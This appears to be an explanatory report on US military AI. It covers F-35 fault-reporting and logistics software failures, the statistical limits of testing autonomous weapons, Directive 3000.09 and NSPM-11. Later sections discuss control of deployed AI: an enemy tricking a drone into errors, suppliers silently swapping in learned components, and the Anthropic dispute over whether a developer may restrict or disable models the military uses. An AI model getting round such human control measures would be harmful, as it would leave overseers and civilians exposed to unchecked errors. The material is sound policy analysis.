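A "cost avoided" is the estimated cost of a failure that did not happen, so it depends heavily on how many of the removed parts would have failed. Suppose a pump failure costs $200,000, a replacement costs $20,000, and mechanics replace ten pumps that each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. An office that counts ten avoided failures will claim $2 million. On average, the replacements prevent only one failure, which saves $200,000, the same amount the ten replacements cost.

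The Navy's figure is stronger because it counts events that pilots reported. These events had risen from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in fiscal year 2017, and the 80 per cent fall came after the Navy introduced a tool in 2019 that flags deteriorating components. Other changes could have contributed, but the size of the drop suggests that the tool helped.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, reports an 8.1 per cent rise in the C-5's mission-capable rate within ten months of introducing a tool from another company, PavCon. It is impossible to tell from this rise alone how much was due to the software, because other changes, such as a large delivery of spare parts, could also raise the rate.

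The 25 per cent figure comes from Ed Abbo, C3 AI's chief technology officer, who said that PANDA "has the potential" to increase availability by up to that much across the whole Air Force (C3 AI, 2025). It is not a measured result. A 32 per cent cut in downtime, which the Marine Corps reported for its vehicles, would raise availability by 25 per cent only in a fleet that started with about 56 per cent of its aircraft available. A fleet that started at 80 per cent would have to eliminate all its downtime, including scheduled overhauls, for the same increase.

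### A larger contract and cautious officials

In May 2025 the Rapid Sustainment Office raised the limit on C3 AI's contract from $100 million to $450 million through October 2029. The Air Force can order up to that amount but is not committed to spending it. In June, C3 AI (2025) announced the first order after the increase, worth $13 million, to add aircraft types and sensor models.

C3 AI's website lists PANDA as covering 3,110 Air Force aircraft of 16 types, with more than 800 active users. But the company's May 2025 announcement mentioned monitoring components on only "hundreds of aircraft" and named five types: the B-1B, C-5, KC-135, C-17 and C-130J. The larger figure may count every aircraft for which PANDA holds any forecast. The number of types is weak evidence of progress, since the Inspector General had already counted 16 in January 2022, when the Air Force was using earlier forecasting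 tools. The U.S. Air Force's *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit* reports that PANDA routinely produces more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts, a figure that measures output rather than accuracy.

C3 AI believes PANDA may be the Pentagon's largest AI system in regular use. But Air Force officials told reporters in July 2026 that most efforts to use AI in maintenance as a whole were still experiments or market research (DefenseScoop, *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment*, 2026). The Air Force already used forecasting software on engines for the T-38 trainer and the C-130, and planned to extend it to the F100 fighter engine. It was experimenting with forecasts of which parts would ground F-16s, and expected to add AI maintenance tools to the B-52 within a year. John Sneden, who runs the Air Force's engine programmes,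 said the service typically used such tools on engines similar to commercial ones, for which civilian operators already use them (McDonald, *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts*, 2026).

Other projects aim more directly to reduce mechanics' workload. Nicholaus Saacks, an Army official, said the Army wanted to relieve soldiers of some "cognitive and administrative burden" (Federal News Network, *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance*, 2026). In the Air Force, airmen built the Advanced Maintenance Analytics and Troubleshooting System (AMATS) for the C-130J. It helps mechanics find the cause of a fault and forecasts when it might recur. Roza reports that AMATS has saved $180 million in maintenance costs.

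AMATS could improve forecasts as well as repairs. If it helps mechanics identify the one broken part instead of replacing five, they will use fewer spares and leave a more accurate record for later models. But the Air Force did not buy access to the C-130J's detailed system data when it first bought the aircraft, because it believed the C-130J could largely diagnose itself. Retired Master Sergeant Aaron Cordroch, who helped develop AMATS, compared the aircraft's fault messages to a car's "check engine" light. Brigadier General William Ottati, who oversees the Air Force's transport and tanker programmes, now asks AI suppliers where their data comes from and how they will deal with bad records.

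## The F-35's fault reporting and logistics software

Lockheed Martin designed the F-35 fighter to report its own faults. It also built the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which was supposed to turn each report into a repair job and an order for parts. A squadron would need few people to diagnose faults if the reports were accurate and the records complete, but for much of the F-35's service they have been neither accurate nor complete.

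### From a fault code to a spare part

If a fuel pump on an F-35 starts to lose pressure in flight, the aircraft's health-monitoring system, Prognostics and Health Management (PHM), records a health reporting code. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees realistic testing of weapons, describes the system in *F-35 JSF*, a chapter of DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2014. PHM has three parts: one diagnoses existing faults, another forecasts failures by tracking how much life each component has used, and the third manages the data.

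After landing, mechanics download the codes. This used to take about an hour, because a secure facility had to process everything the aircraft had recorded. In July 2014 the programme began issuing a reader that copies only the maintenance data, usually in under five minutes. The squadron's ALIS server then uses the codes to identify the faulty part. Mechanics see the aircraft's maintenance records on rugged laptops, and another ALIS application orders the new pump. The squadron's server exchanges data with a national server and with a central system at Lockheed Martin in Fort Worth, Texas. ALIS works fully only while all three are connected, according to DOT&E (2024).

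The new pump should arrive with an electronic record of its identity and history, and mechanics may not install it until they have an accurate one. The rule is there for safety, because a part that has used up its safe life can fail in flight. But a missing record can ground an aircraft even if the new pump works.

### A false alarm every 14 minutes

DOT&E compared the diagnostic system with its requirements in May 2013 and again a year later.

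| Measure | Required | May 2013 | May 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-critical failures the system is able to detect | 98% | 74% | 81% |
| Detectable failures it correctly detects | 98% | 73% | 81% |
| Electronic faults it traces to a single component | 90% | 77% | 72% |
| Flight hours between false alarms | 50 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Flight hours between false alarms about flight safety | 450 | 69 | 170 |

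An interval of 0.23 hours is about 14 minutes, so a two-hour flight would produce eight or nine false alarms. At the required rate, only one such flight in 25 would produce any. The system also missed many real faults. If the first three percentages apply one after another, then out of every 100 mission-critical electronic failures in 2014, the system could detect 81, did detect 66, and traced 47 to the right component. The requirements imply that it should have traced 86.

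In April 2015 Michael Turner, chair of a House subcommittee on air forces, told a hearing that ALIS had an 80 per cent false-positive rate, a figure Turner had heard on a visit to Eglin Air Force Base (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said*). The figure is second-hand, but it fits the test data, which show one false alarm every 0.23 hours, or 4.3 an hour. In late 2013 the F-35A, the Air Force's version, needed unscheduled maintenance about once every 0.82 flight hours, or 1.2 times an hour. If each of those events had raised one correct alarm, 78 per cent of all alarms would have been false.

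Mechanics coped by running the aircraft's built-in tests themselves, adding inspections and consulting the contractor's staff. DOT&E found that these workarounds helped but took more labour and reduced the number of flights. PHM could not yet forecast any failures.

These figures are for an immature aircraft. The requirements applied to a fleet with 200,000 flight hours, including at least 50,000 on each version, and the US fleet reached that point only in early 2022.

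Even the failure counts were hard to trust. By September 2014, about 30 of nearly 100 aircraft had an improved version of the actuator that moves the horizontal tail. The programme stopped counting failures of the old version but still counted the flight hours of every aircraft, which inflated the average time between failures. If 100 aircraft, 30 of them modified, each flew ten hours and every actuator failed once per 100 hours, there would be ten failures in 1,000 hours. Counting only the three on modified aircraft would give 333 hours between failures instead of 100. A forecast based on that figure would leave parts in place far too long.

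### Sound aircraft with bad records

ALIS also grounded aircraft that were fit to fly. In 2014 testers found that a manual override did not work properly, so ALIS wrongly listed aircraft as unable to fly missions, and the next version had the same fault. More than four years later, Robert Behler, then the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, was still reporting wrongly grounded aircraft, according to Air Force Times' *Bad data in F-35 logistics system resulting in lost missions* (2019).

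Users at all five F-35 sites visited for GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) said that electronic part records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing, although ALIS had become faster at some tasks. One site had between zero and 400 such problems a week over six months in 2019. Bloomberg's *F-35’s $17 Billion Diagnostic System Rife With Flaws, GAO Says* reports that crews at one base estimated they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year manually tracking information that ALIS should have captured, which is roughly the work of three to five full-time mechanics.

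Even a low error rate can cause this much trouble, because each aircraft has so many parts. As a hypothetical example, if each aircraft had 500 parts with individual records and one record in 1,000 were wrong, about 39 per cent of aircraft would have at least one bad record. If any bad record grounded an aircraft, 99.9 per cent accuracy would be far too low.

Mechanics often knew that they had installed the part correctly and that it was safe. Squadron leaders therefore sometimes accepted the risk and flew aircraft that ALIS had marked as grounded, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2020). They were probably right in many cases, but an officer who has overridden ten mistaken groundings has less reason to look closely at the eleventh, which may involve a part that really has reached its limit.

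The operational tests of 2018 and 2019 found the same problems. The electronic records for arriving parts were often missing or obviously wrong, so mechanics had to ask an ALIS administrator for help or send a request to the contractor. In March 2019 an F-35B unit practising intensive operations at Yuma, Arizona, had to stop for two days because ALIS was unavailable. DOT&E concluded that ALIS "impeded, rather than facilitated, effective maintenance operations".

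The Pentagon's own inventory of spare parts is no better. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) summarises reviews by the DoD Inspector General and the Defense Contract Management Agency that found the department lacked an accurate and complete list of F-35 parts. GAO also found no records of how many parts the department had bought or where they all were. The designated property system did not capture changes as they happened, and many of its records were incomplete. A planner using this data may buy a pump the government already owns while an aircraft elsewhere waits for one.

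### ODIN, the replacement

In January 2020 the Pentagon began replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), a cloud-based system with newer computers and software that developers can update in small pieces. It planned to move every unit to ODIN by December 2022.

By February 2024 squadrons were receiving the new computers, which still ran ALIS software. Mechanics said the equipment was faster, but many of the old software problems remained. Faster computers help when pages load slowly, but they do not correct wrong serial numbers. Developers had not yet repackaged ALIS into separate modules, the first step towards new software. The programme expected to finish replacing the squadron servers in 2025.

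DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) still describes ALIS as the system that tracks maintenance. It recommends correcting known cybersecurity faults in ALIS before moving the software to ODIN, so the transition was still incomplete more than three years after the original deadline.

The report also identifies a gap in the fault data. Pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. ALIS cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have often failed to mention them afterwards, so software faults are undercounted. DOT&E wants the health-monitoring system to detect the resets and ODIN to record them.

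The Pentagon has started to measure ODIN's performance. GAO first asked for such measures for ALIS in 2014. In April 2026 the department showed that it had set targets, such as for how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks, and had a way to track ODIN's effect on the share of aircraft ready to fly. GAO then closed its recommendation, but the closure doesn't show that ODIN meets the targets.

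A deployed squadron may also lose its connection. In August 2023 testers took a squadron's unclassified server offline and maintained four F-35As for six flying days using only the laptops. Reconnecting and updating the records took another three flying days. The unit had time to prepare but still found Lockheed Martin's instructions incomplete. An unexpected disconnection would probably be harder to handle, and mechanics would have to re-enter more information by hand, which is one way errors get into the records.

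### Fewer aircraft ready to fly

The US fleet has grown to more than 800 F-35s, but a smaller share of them is ready than before. GAO measures readiness both by the share of time that aircraft can fly at least one of their missions and by the share of time that they can fly all of their missions.

| Fiscal year | At least one mission | All missions |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 67% | 38% |
| 2025 | 44% | 25% |
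| Goal for 2030 | 80% | 65% |

Logistics software is probably not the main cause of the F-35's low availability. The programme office blames too few spare parts, slow repairs, corrosion and inefficient maintenance. Air Force officials said that availability also fell in 2025 partly because the programme had accepted new aircraft that could not fly missions until late software arrived. DOT&E had found that some measures of reliability improved after 2019 with little apparent effect on availability, and that more spare parts would help most in the short term.

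Better records and forecasts could still help with spares. According to GAO, the programme office's 2024 review found that maintenance staff reordered parts only once they had none left, although they had the data to forecast when to reorder. ALIS was supposed to prevent this. The office now wants an extra $13.7 billion through fiscal year 2031, including $7.3 billion for parts and repair materials. It is also counting its equipment, but through fiscal year 2025 it covered only equipment worth more than $1 million. Checks in 2026 relied on data that contractors provided during site visits, so the inventory will repeat any errors in the contractors' records.

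### Rights to the maker's data

A government may own an aircraft without owning the technical data needed to check its warnings, such as design limits, repair instructions and descriptions of how components behave. The contract determines which data the government receives and whether it may use them itself or share them with another company.

Suppose the maker's software orders a pump replacement whenever vibration passes 5 units. In one year it raises 100 warnings, and the repair shop finds that 20 of those pumps were failing. With the shop's findings, the government can calculate that 20 per cent of the warnings were correct. To find out whether a limit of 6 would work better, it also needs each pump's vibration reading.

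Suppose those readings show that 50 of the 80 good pumps, but only one of the 20 failing ones, peaked between 5 and 6 units. The higher limit would produce 49 warnings, 19 of them correct, which raises the success rate to 39 per cent. If a replacement costs $20,000 and a failure $200,000, the change would save $1 million in needless replacements and cost an extra $180,000 for the missed failure. The government cannot do this calculation without the readings, and if it has no right to change the limit, it has to ask the maker to do so and may have to pay for the work.

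F-35 mechanics also depend on the contractor for repairs. In October 2014 the programme had verified only 67 per cent of the maintenance instructions it had identified as necessary, excluding those for the engine and the stealth coating. Mechanics with missing or inadequate instructions had to ask the contractor for help, and 641 of their requests were open. In 2025 they still could not repair significant corrosion without contractor support because they lacked technical data. Officials told GAO in 2023 that the cost of buying data and long negotiations with suppliers had kept many planned improvements from starting.

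Buying all the data and rights would be expensive, because companies spend their own money on designs and charge heavily for rights that a competitor could use, and much of the data would go unread. A narrower purchase would cover sensor readings, alarm limits, repair findings and permission for an independent engineer to test changes. The best time to negotiate is before choosing the aircraft, when the maker still has a competitor. GAO warned in 2014 that data left out of the original deal might be unavailable or unaffordable years later. The Pentagon agreed that it needed a long-term plan for these rights, but as of 2026 it had not fully carried this out.

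Independent records also matter when the government pays for performance. Between 2020 and 2023, Lockheed Martin could earn fees based on the share of time that F-35s could fly all their missions. The contract allowed adjustments for problems outside the company's control, such as damage caused by a military unit. They moved the result into a higher payment band in 19 of 39 periods. GAO estimated that the company collected more than $55 million, compared with about $30 million without the adjustments. GAO thought the adjustments appeared valid under the contract, but an official would need a reliable record of why each aircraft was out of service to challenge one.

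### The V-22 gearbox warnings

The crew of a US Air Force CV-22B Osprey received warnings about a real fault before the aircraft crashed off Yakushima, Japan, on 29 November 2023, killing all eight people aboard. A magnetic detector in the left gearbox had caught metal chips in the oil. The detector can burn off small chips with an electric pulse, and it reported five such burns before a final alert showed that chips remained. These burns are common on the Osprey and often come from normal wear, so crews had reason to regard a single one as minor, and each successful burn seemed to clear the problem. Under the procedures, crews had to land "as soon as practical" after the third burn, which left the timing to the pilot. The Air Force's investigation, published in August 2024, found that a gear had broken up and destroyed the drive system. It also found that the pilot's decision to continue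 instead of landing sooner was a cause of the crash.

The aircraft had recorded growing vibration in the drive system, but the cockpit did not display it, and mechanics could normally read the data only after landing. If the crew had seen the vibration data, they might have recognised that these chips were different from the usual ones. In December 2025 reviews, the Navy and GAO called for gears made from purer steel, better drive-system monitoring, and more sharing of safety information between the services that fly the Osprey. For the F-35 too, reducing false alarms is partly a safety measure, because a pilot or mechanic who has seen hundreds of harmless alerts needs some way to recognise the dangerous one.

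## Rules for testing, approving and limiting military AI

Someone must judge whether a drone, a targeting program or a forecast of equipment failure works well enough before armed forces rely on it. Testers supply most of the evidence, and in the United States senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered an update of those approval rules in June 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its models.

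### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a drone has an unknown chance p of making a dangerous error on any one flight. If the flights are independent, the chance of n flights in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers who have seen no errors rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

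(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 flights without an error, the error rate could still be about 10 per cent. After 300, it could still be 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free flights, or nearly three years of testing at 20 flights a week.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. A drone that has flown 30 times without an error may be excellent, but the testers can't know that yet. The method can also fail good drones. A drone that errs on average once in 3,000 flights is three times better than a standard of 1 in 1,000, yet it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 flights without an error.

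An error doesn't have to end the trial, but it makes the trial longer.

| Errors seen in n flights | Upper limit on the error rate | Flights needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | About 7,800 |

Testers need to choose the number of flights beforehand. If they keep flying until the results look good enough, they will pass bad drones more than 5 per cent of the time.

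The flights also have to differ from one another. If testers fly the same 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the software reacts in nearly the same way every time, the 3,000 flights provide little more evidence than 30 would. The upper limit is then closer to 10 per cent than to 0.1 per cent.

Nobody can test every scenario. Ten conditions, such as light, weather and type of target, with five settings each, make nearly ten million combinations. Testing them all at one a minute would take more than 18 years. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, therefore recommends design of experiments, a set of statistical methods for getting the most information from a limited number of tests. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings at least once, but they may still miss an error that occurs only when three settings combine, such as snow, low sun and a tank that has lost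 its turret.

### After an update or in a new place

The 3,000 flights are evidence about one version of the software in the conditions tested. Suppose 2,700 of them took place over desert and 300 over snow, all without an error. If a unit takes the drone to the Arctic, only the 300 snow flights are directly relevant, and the upper limit on the drone's error rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Without any snow flights, the tests would set no limit on the error rate in the Arctic.

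An update raises a similar problem, because the new version has not yet flown. Engineers can argue that most of the software is unchanged, but a short round of new tests can support that argument only for common faults. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that an update has introduced a dangerous fault. After 200 flights without the fault appearing, that chance would fall to about 0.2 per cent if the fault would appear on 1 flight in 50, but only to about 7 per cent if it would appear on 1 flight in 500.

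This argument is weaker for learned models than for ordinary software. An engineer who changes one hand-written rule can often show which functions depend on it, but retraining can alter millions of parameters at once. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing warns that rapid changes to a system make it harder to generalise from any one test.

Simulators make it practical to run many more tests. A million simulated flights without an error would put the upper limit on the error rate at 3 in a million, but only for errors that the simulator can reproduce. The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software has a given property for every permitted input. Proofs are much easier for a small program, such as the monitor in run-time assurance, than for a large neural network.

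### Two kinds of testing and a smaller test office

Developmental testers work with engineers to check whether a system meets its specification. The February 2025 guidebook offers advice on developmental testing. In operational tests, typical troops use the system in conditions as close to combat as practical. DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

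The guidebook's main advice is to bring testers in while developers are still building the model, partly to make sure its requirements are testable. For example, testers can measure whether a drone detects at least 95 of 100 trucks at three kilometres in falling snow, but a requirement that it "recognise vehicles reliably" is too vague to test. Testers should also help shape the concept of employment, the plan for how forces will use the system, and check whether operators' trust in it matches its real performance.

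The first edition leaves the testing of generative AI and a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to later releases. Maven used generative language models to rank targets, and agents trained with reinforcement learning flew the X-62A, so the guidance is least complete for some of the newest systems.

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46. The official reason was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

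DOT&E's work overlaps somewhat with that of each service's own operational testers. But those testers belong to the service that wants the weapon, while DOT&E is independent of the services and reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. DOT&E published the F-35's rate of one false alarm every 14 minutes. The saving would also look small beside the cost of fielding one major weapon with a serious fault because nobody outside the programme checked it.

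DOT&E's annual report of March 2026 mostly supports the push for speed. It calls for strong measures to reduce or even eliminate the separation between tests by contractors, developmental testers and operational testers. Combining these tests makes sense when it produces realistic data early, because faults are cheaper to fix then. But evaluators may come to depend on data from a contractor who chose the test conditions and knows which flights went badly. They could reduce that risk by getting the record of every flight and choosing some of the test conditions themselves.

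### Ranges, stand-ins and measures

Testers also lack test sites and equipment. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same DOT&E annual report, lists what they need, and several items relate directly to the systems in the earlier cases.

- For uncrewed systems, ranges need stand-ins for enemy drones that somebody keeps up to date. They also need safe areas with allotted radio frequencies, where many vehicles can operate together while instruments record the effect on the mission.
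- For autonomous systems, the office wants a credible synthetic range, where developers can connect the real software and hardware to a simulated battlefield.
- For air defence, the Army no longer has fighter aircraft of its own to play the enemy when testers evaluate how well a system tracks and identifies targets. It has to borrow them from other services.
- For drone swarms, the Navy will need accredited stand-ins to test the lasers that are supposed to protect its ships.

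Test ranges need better recording as much as better targets. Testers cannot count the vehicles the software missed unless they know exactly where each one was during the test, so the office wants every range to have several independent ways of collecting this data.

Simulation can't yet fill the gaps because, according to the chapter, adversaries are developing weapons faster than testers can produce validated, detailed models of them. Intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships. Tests against those two models give little evidence of how the equipment will cope with other threats.

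The office also found that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analysis. It plans to study the department's test workforce to understand the effect of recent staff reductions and find gaps in expertise.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had reached similar conclusions a year earlier. Its *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. It also asks for measures that testers can use to check broad principles. To test the Pentagon's ethical principle that AI should be "equitable", for example, somebody has to turn it into a number, such as the largest acceptable difference in error rates between groups of people.

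Technical scores may also fail to predict results in the field. A recognition model could improve from 80 to 90 per cent accuracy without helping a unit if the extra detections arrive too late to use. CNAS therefore wants testers, operators and programme staff to keep revising their measures together.

CNAS is also concerned about "hidden AI", meaning AI components that users and testers don't know are there. For example, a supplier might replace a hand-written tracking formula with a learned one in a routine update. Testers would then run the usual software checks without looking for brittleness or distribution shift. CNAS recommends contracts that require companies to disclose such components.

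CNAS also argues for adapting the safety rules for tests. An uncrewed aircraft can take risks that would be unacceptable with a pilot aboard, so unnecessarily strict rules slow testing without protecting anyone. This is sound for crew safety, but people nearby still need protection, as the capsized boat in California showed.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Operational testing applies to weapons of all kinds, but the Pentagon has extra rules for those that can select their own targets. These rules are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised, as far as published versions show, in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to coordinate reviews, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

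The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the revision, says that phrase never appears in Pentagon policy.

The Pentagon has no formal definition of "appropriate" human judgement. Just Security cites a 2016 American statement at the United Nations that called the standard deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun for ten minutes against incoming missiles may exercise enough judgement by deciding when to switch it on and off. That would be far too little for a drone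 that hunts trucks in a town for six hours, because civilians may drive into the area long after the decision to launch.

A fixed rule, such as requiring human approval of every shot, would prohibit some defences that have to react within seconds. But the standard's flexibility also makes it hard to enforce, because an officer and an inspector can disagree about what was appropriate without either being clearly wrong.

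The directive is more specific about testing, and requires developers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. After operational testing, engineers must check that each later change has not weakened critical safety features, and automate those checks where they can. A change in the weapon's operating environment may also require new tests. These rules address the update problem, but rerunning old tests will mostly catch errors that those tests were designed to find.

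Whether senior officials must review a weapon depends on how forces will use it.

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Exempt |
| Operator-supervised defence of a crewed base, ship or vehicle against fast or massed attacks | Exempt, if it targets equipment rather than people |
| Operator-supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles | Exempt, if it targets equipment rather than people |
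| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment | Exempt |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Required before formal development and again before fielding |

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff carry out the first review. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need, but not the separate legal review. The directive excludes some systems, including cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles.

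The first exemption covers an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon only if, after losing its radio link, it does not select a target that no authorised operator has chosen. A cheap attack drone that keeps following the truck its pilot marked is therefore exempt, but it needs the review if it is designed to pick another when it loses that truck behind trees.

An exempt weapon can still be unsafe. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for an exemption as the supervised defence of a base, yet Patriot batteries killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The directive still requires testing of exempt weapons, but the most senior officials may never see the results.

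Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes the outlet's repeated requests for information on how the department was carrying them out. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still largely unforthcoming. According to Just Security, no report has identified an offensive, fully autonomous American weapon in use, but the Pentagon has not directly ruled it out. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress required periodic reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which may give at least its members a clearer view.

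### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Public accounts do not establish whether the Pentagon met that deadline. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the department must then review the directive every year, its first fixed revision cycle.

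The official case for the memorandum is that American forces need the best AI quickly and that it must be dependable. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear lines of accountability. Yearly reviews make sense because the technology changes so fast, and the rules have gaps. The CSIS paper argues that the Pentagon should treat a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover tools like Maven, which it now leaves out because they only recommend targets.

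In a letter to Hegseth, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that an update that weakened safeguards or compressed testing would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). If a badly tested weapon killed people in a country that hosts American forces, that country might close its bases or airspace to them. An enemy could therefore try to trick the weapon into causing such an incident.

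Ordinary testing measures that danger poorly. The 3/n calculation holds only if errors occur by chance, but an enemy who finds one input that makes a drone err can repeat it on every flight. Three thousand flights without an error would give little assurance against such an attack if no tester had tried to cause one. Gallego asked how the department would prevent such manipulation, and whether its autonomous warfare group had anyone assigned to address civilian harm.

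Congress could also set limits that the Pentagon can't change by itself. A Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Both houses would have to pass the rules before they could become law.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The same article describes a January 2026 order requiring companies that supply AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running in Maven, refused contract changes that would have removed its bans on using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

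Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. In a public statement in February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. Anthropic's objection on surveillance was about civil liberties, because the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

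The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a company set the limits on military force, which it said was the role of Congress, the courts and the chain of command. It also argued that commanders can't plan an operation around a supplier's private rules or the chance that the supplier will withdraw its product halfway through.

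The argument against letting suppliers limit how armed forces use their AI is a serious one. Company executives don't answer to elected officials, and if each supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a system built from ten companies' products could be very hard to operate. A supplier's judgement about reliability can also go out of date. If a later model passed demanding tests, it isn't obvious why its supplier should decide whether the results were good enough.

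But a promise to obey the law did not give Anthropic what it had asked for. No American law bans autonomous weapons in general, and the department can rewrite or waive Directive 3000.09, which is its own policy. Buying commercial data about Americans can also be legal on a scale that many people would call mass surveillance.

The reliability argument is strong for current language models, because nobody has published tests that show how often one would choose a wrong target in combat. Without such trials, the 3/n rule can't set a useful limit on the error rate. The argument is weaker against autonomous weapons in general. A missile defence system that uses radar and a few fixed rules may be dependable enough for its task, and a small recognition model could guide a drone without Claude.

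In February and March 2026 the Pentagon not only ended its business with Anthropic but also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage. It issued two designations under different laws, and courts have so far disagreed about them. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

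Neither ruling settles whether a language model is reliable enough to choose targets. The appeals court's concern applies to any company that updates its models, not only Anthropic, because an update can change a model's behaviour, by accident or on purpose. The Pentagon can limit that risk by keeping a fixed copy of the model and testing each new version before using it.

NSPM-11 turned part of the government's position into general policy. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that it bars companies from disabling models that the government has deployed. The memo also directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The ban on disabling models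 protects troops from losing a tool during an operation. But a developer may be the first to discover a dangerous fault in a deployed model. If it can't switch the model off, it needs a fast way to warn someone in the government who can, without fear of losing its contracts.

### Britain's JSP 936

Britain has no exact equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its main rules are in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They apply to AI throughout the ministry, from office software to weapons, so they also cover programs that recommend targets or forecast engine failures.

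JSP 936 puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer serious ones to more senior officials.

The wide scope is an advantage because the target data in the Minab case was wrong before any weapon was involved. A rule that made someone responsible for the software and its data might have helped, while a rule about the missile's autonomy would not have. But for weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as open to interpretation as the American standard. JSP 936 is also internal policy rather than law, so the ministry largely checks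 its own compliance.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

International rules have developed more slowly. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so a single member can block them.

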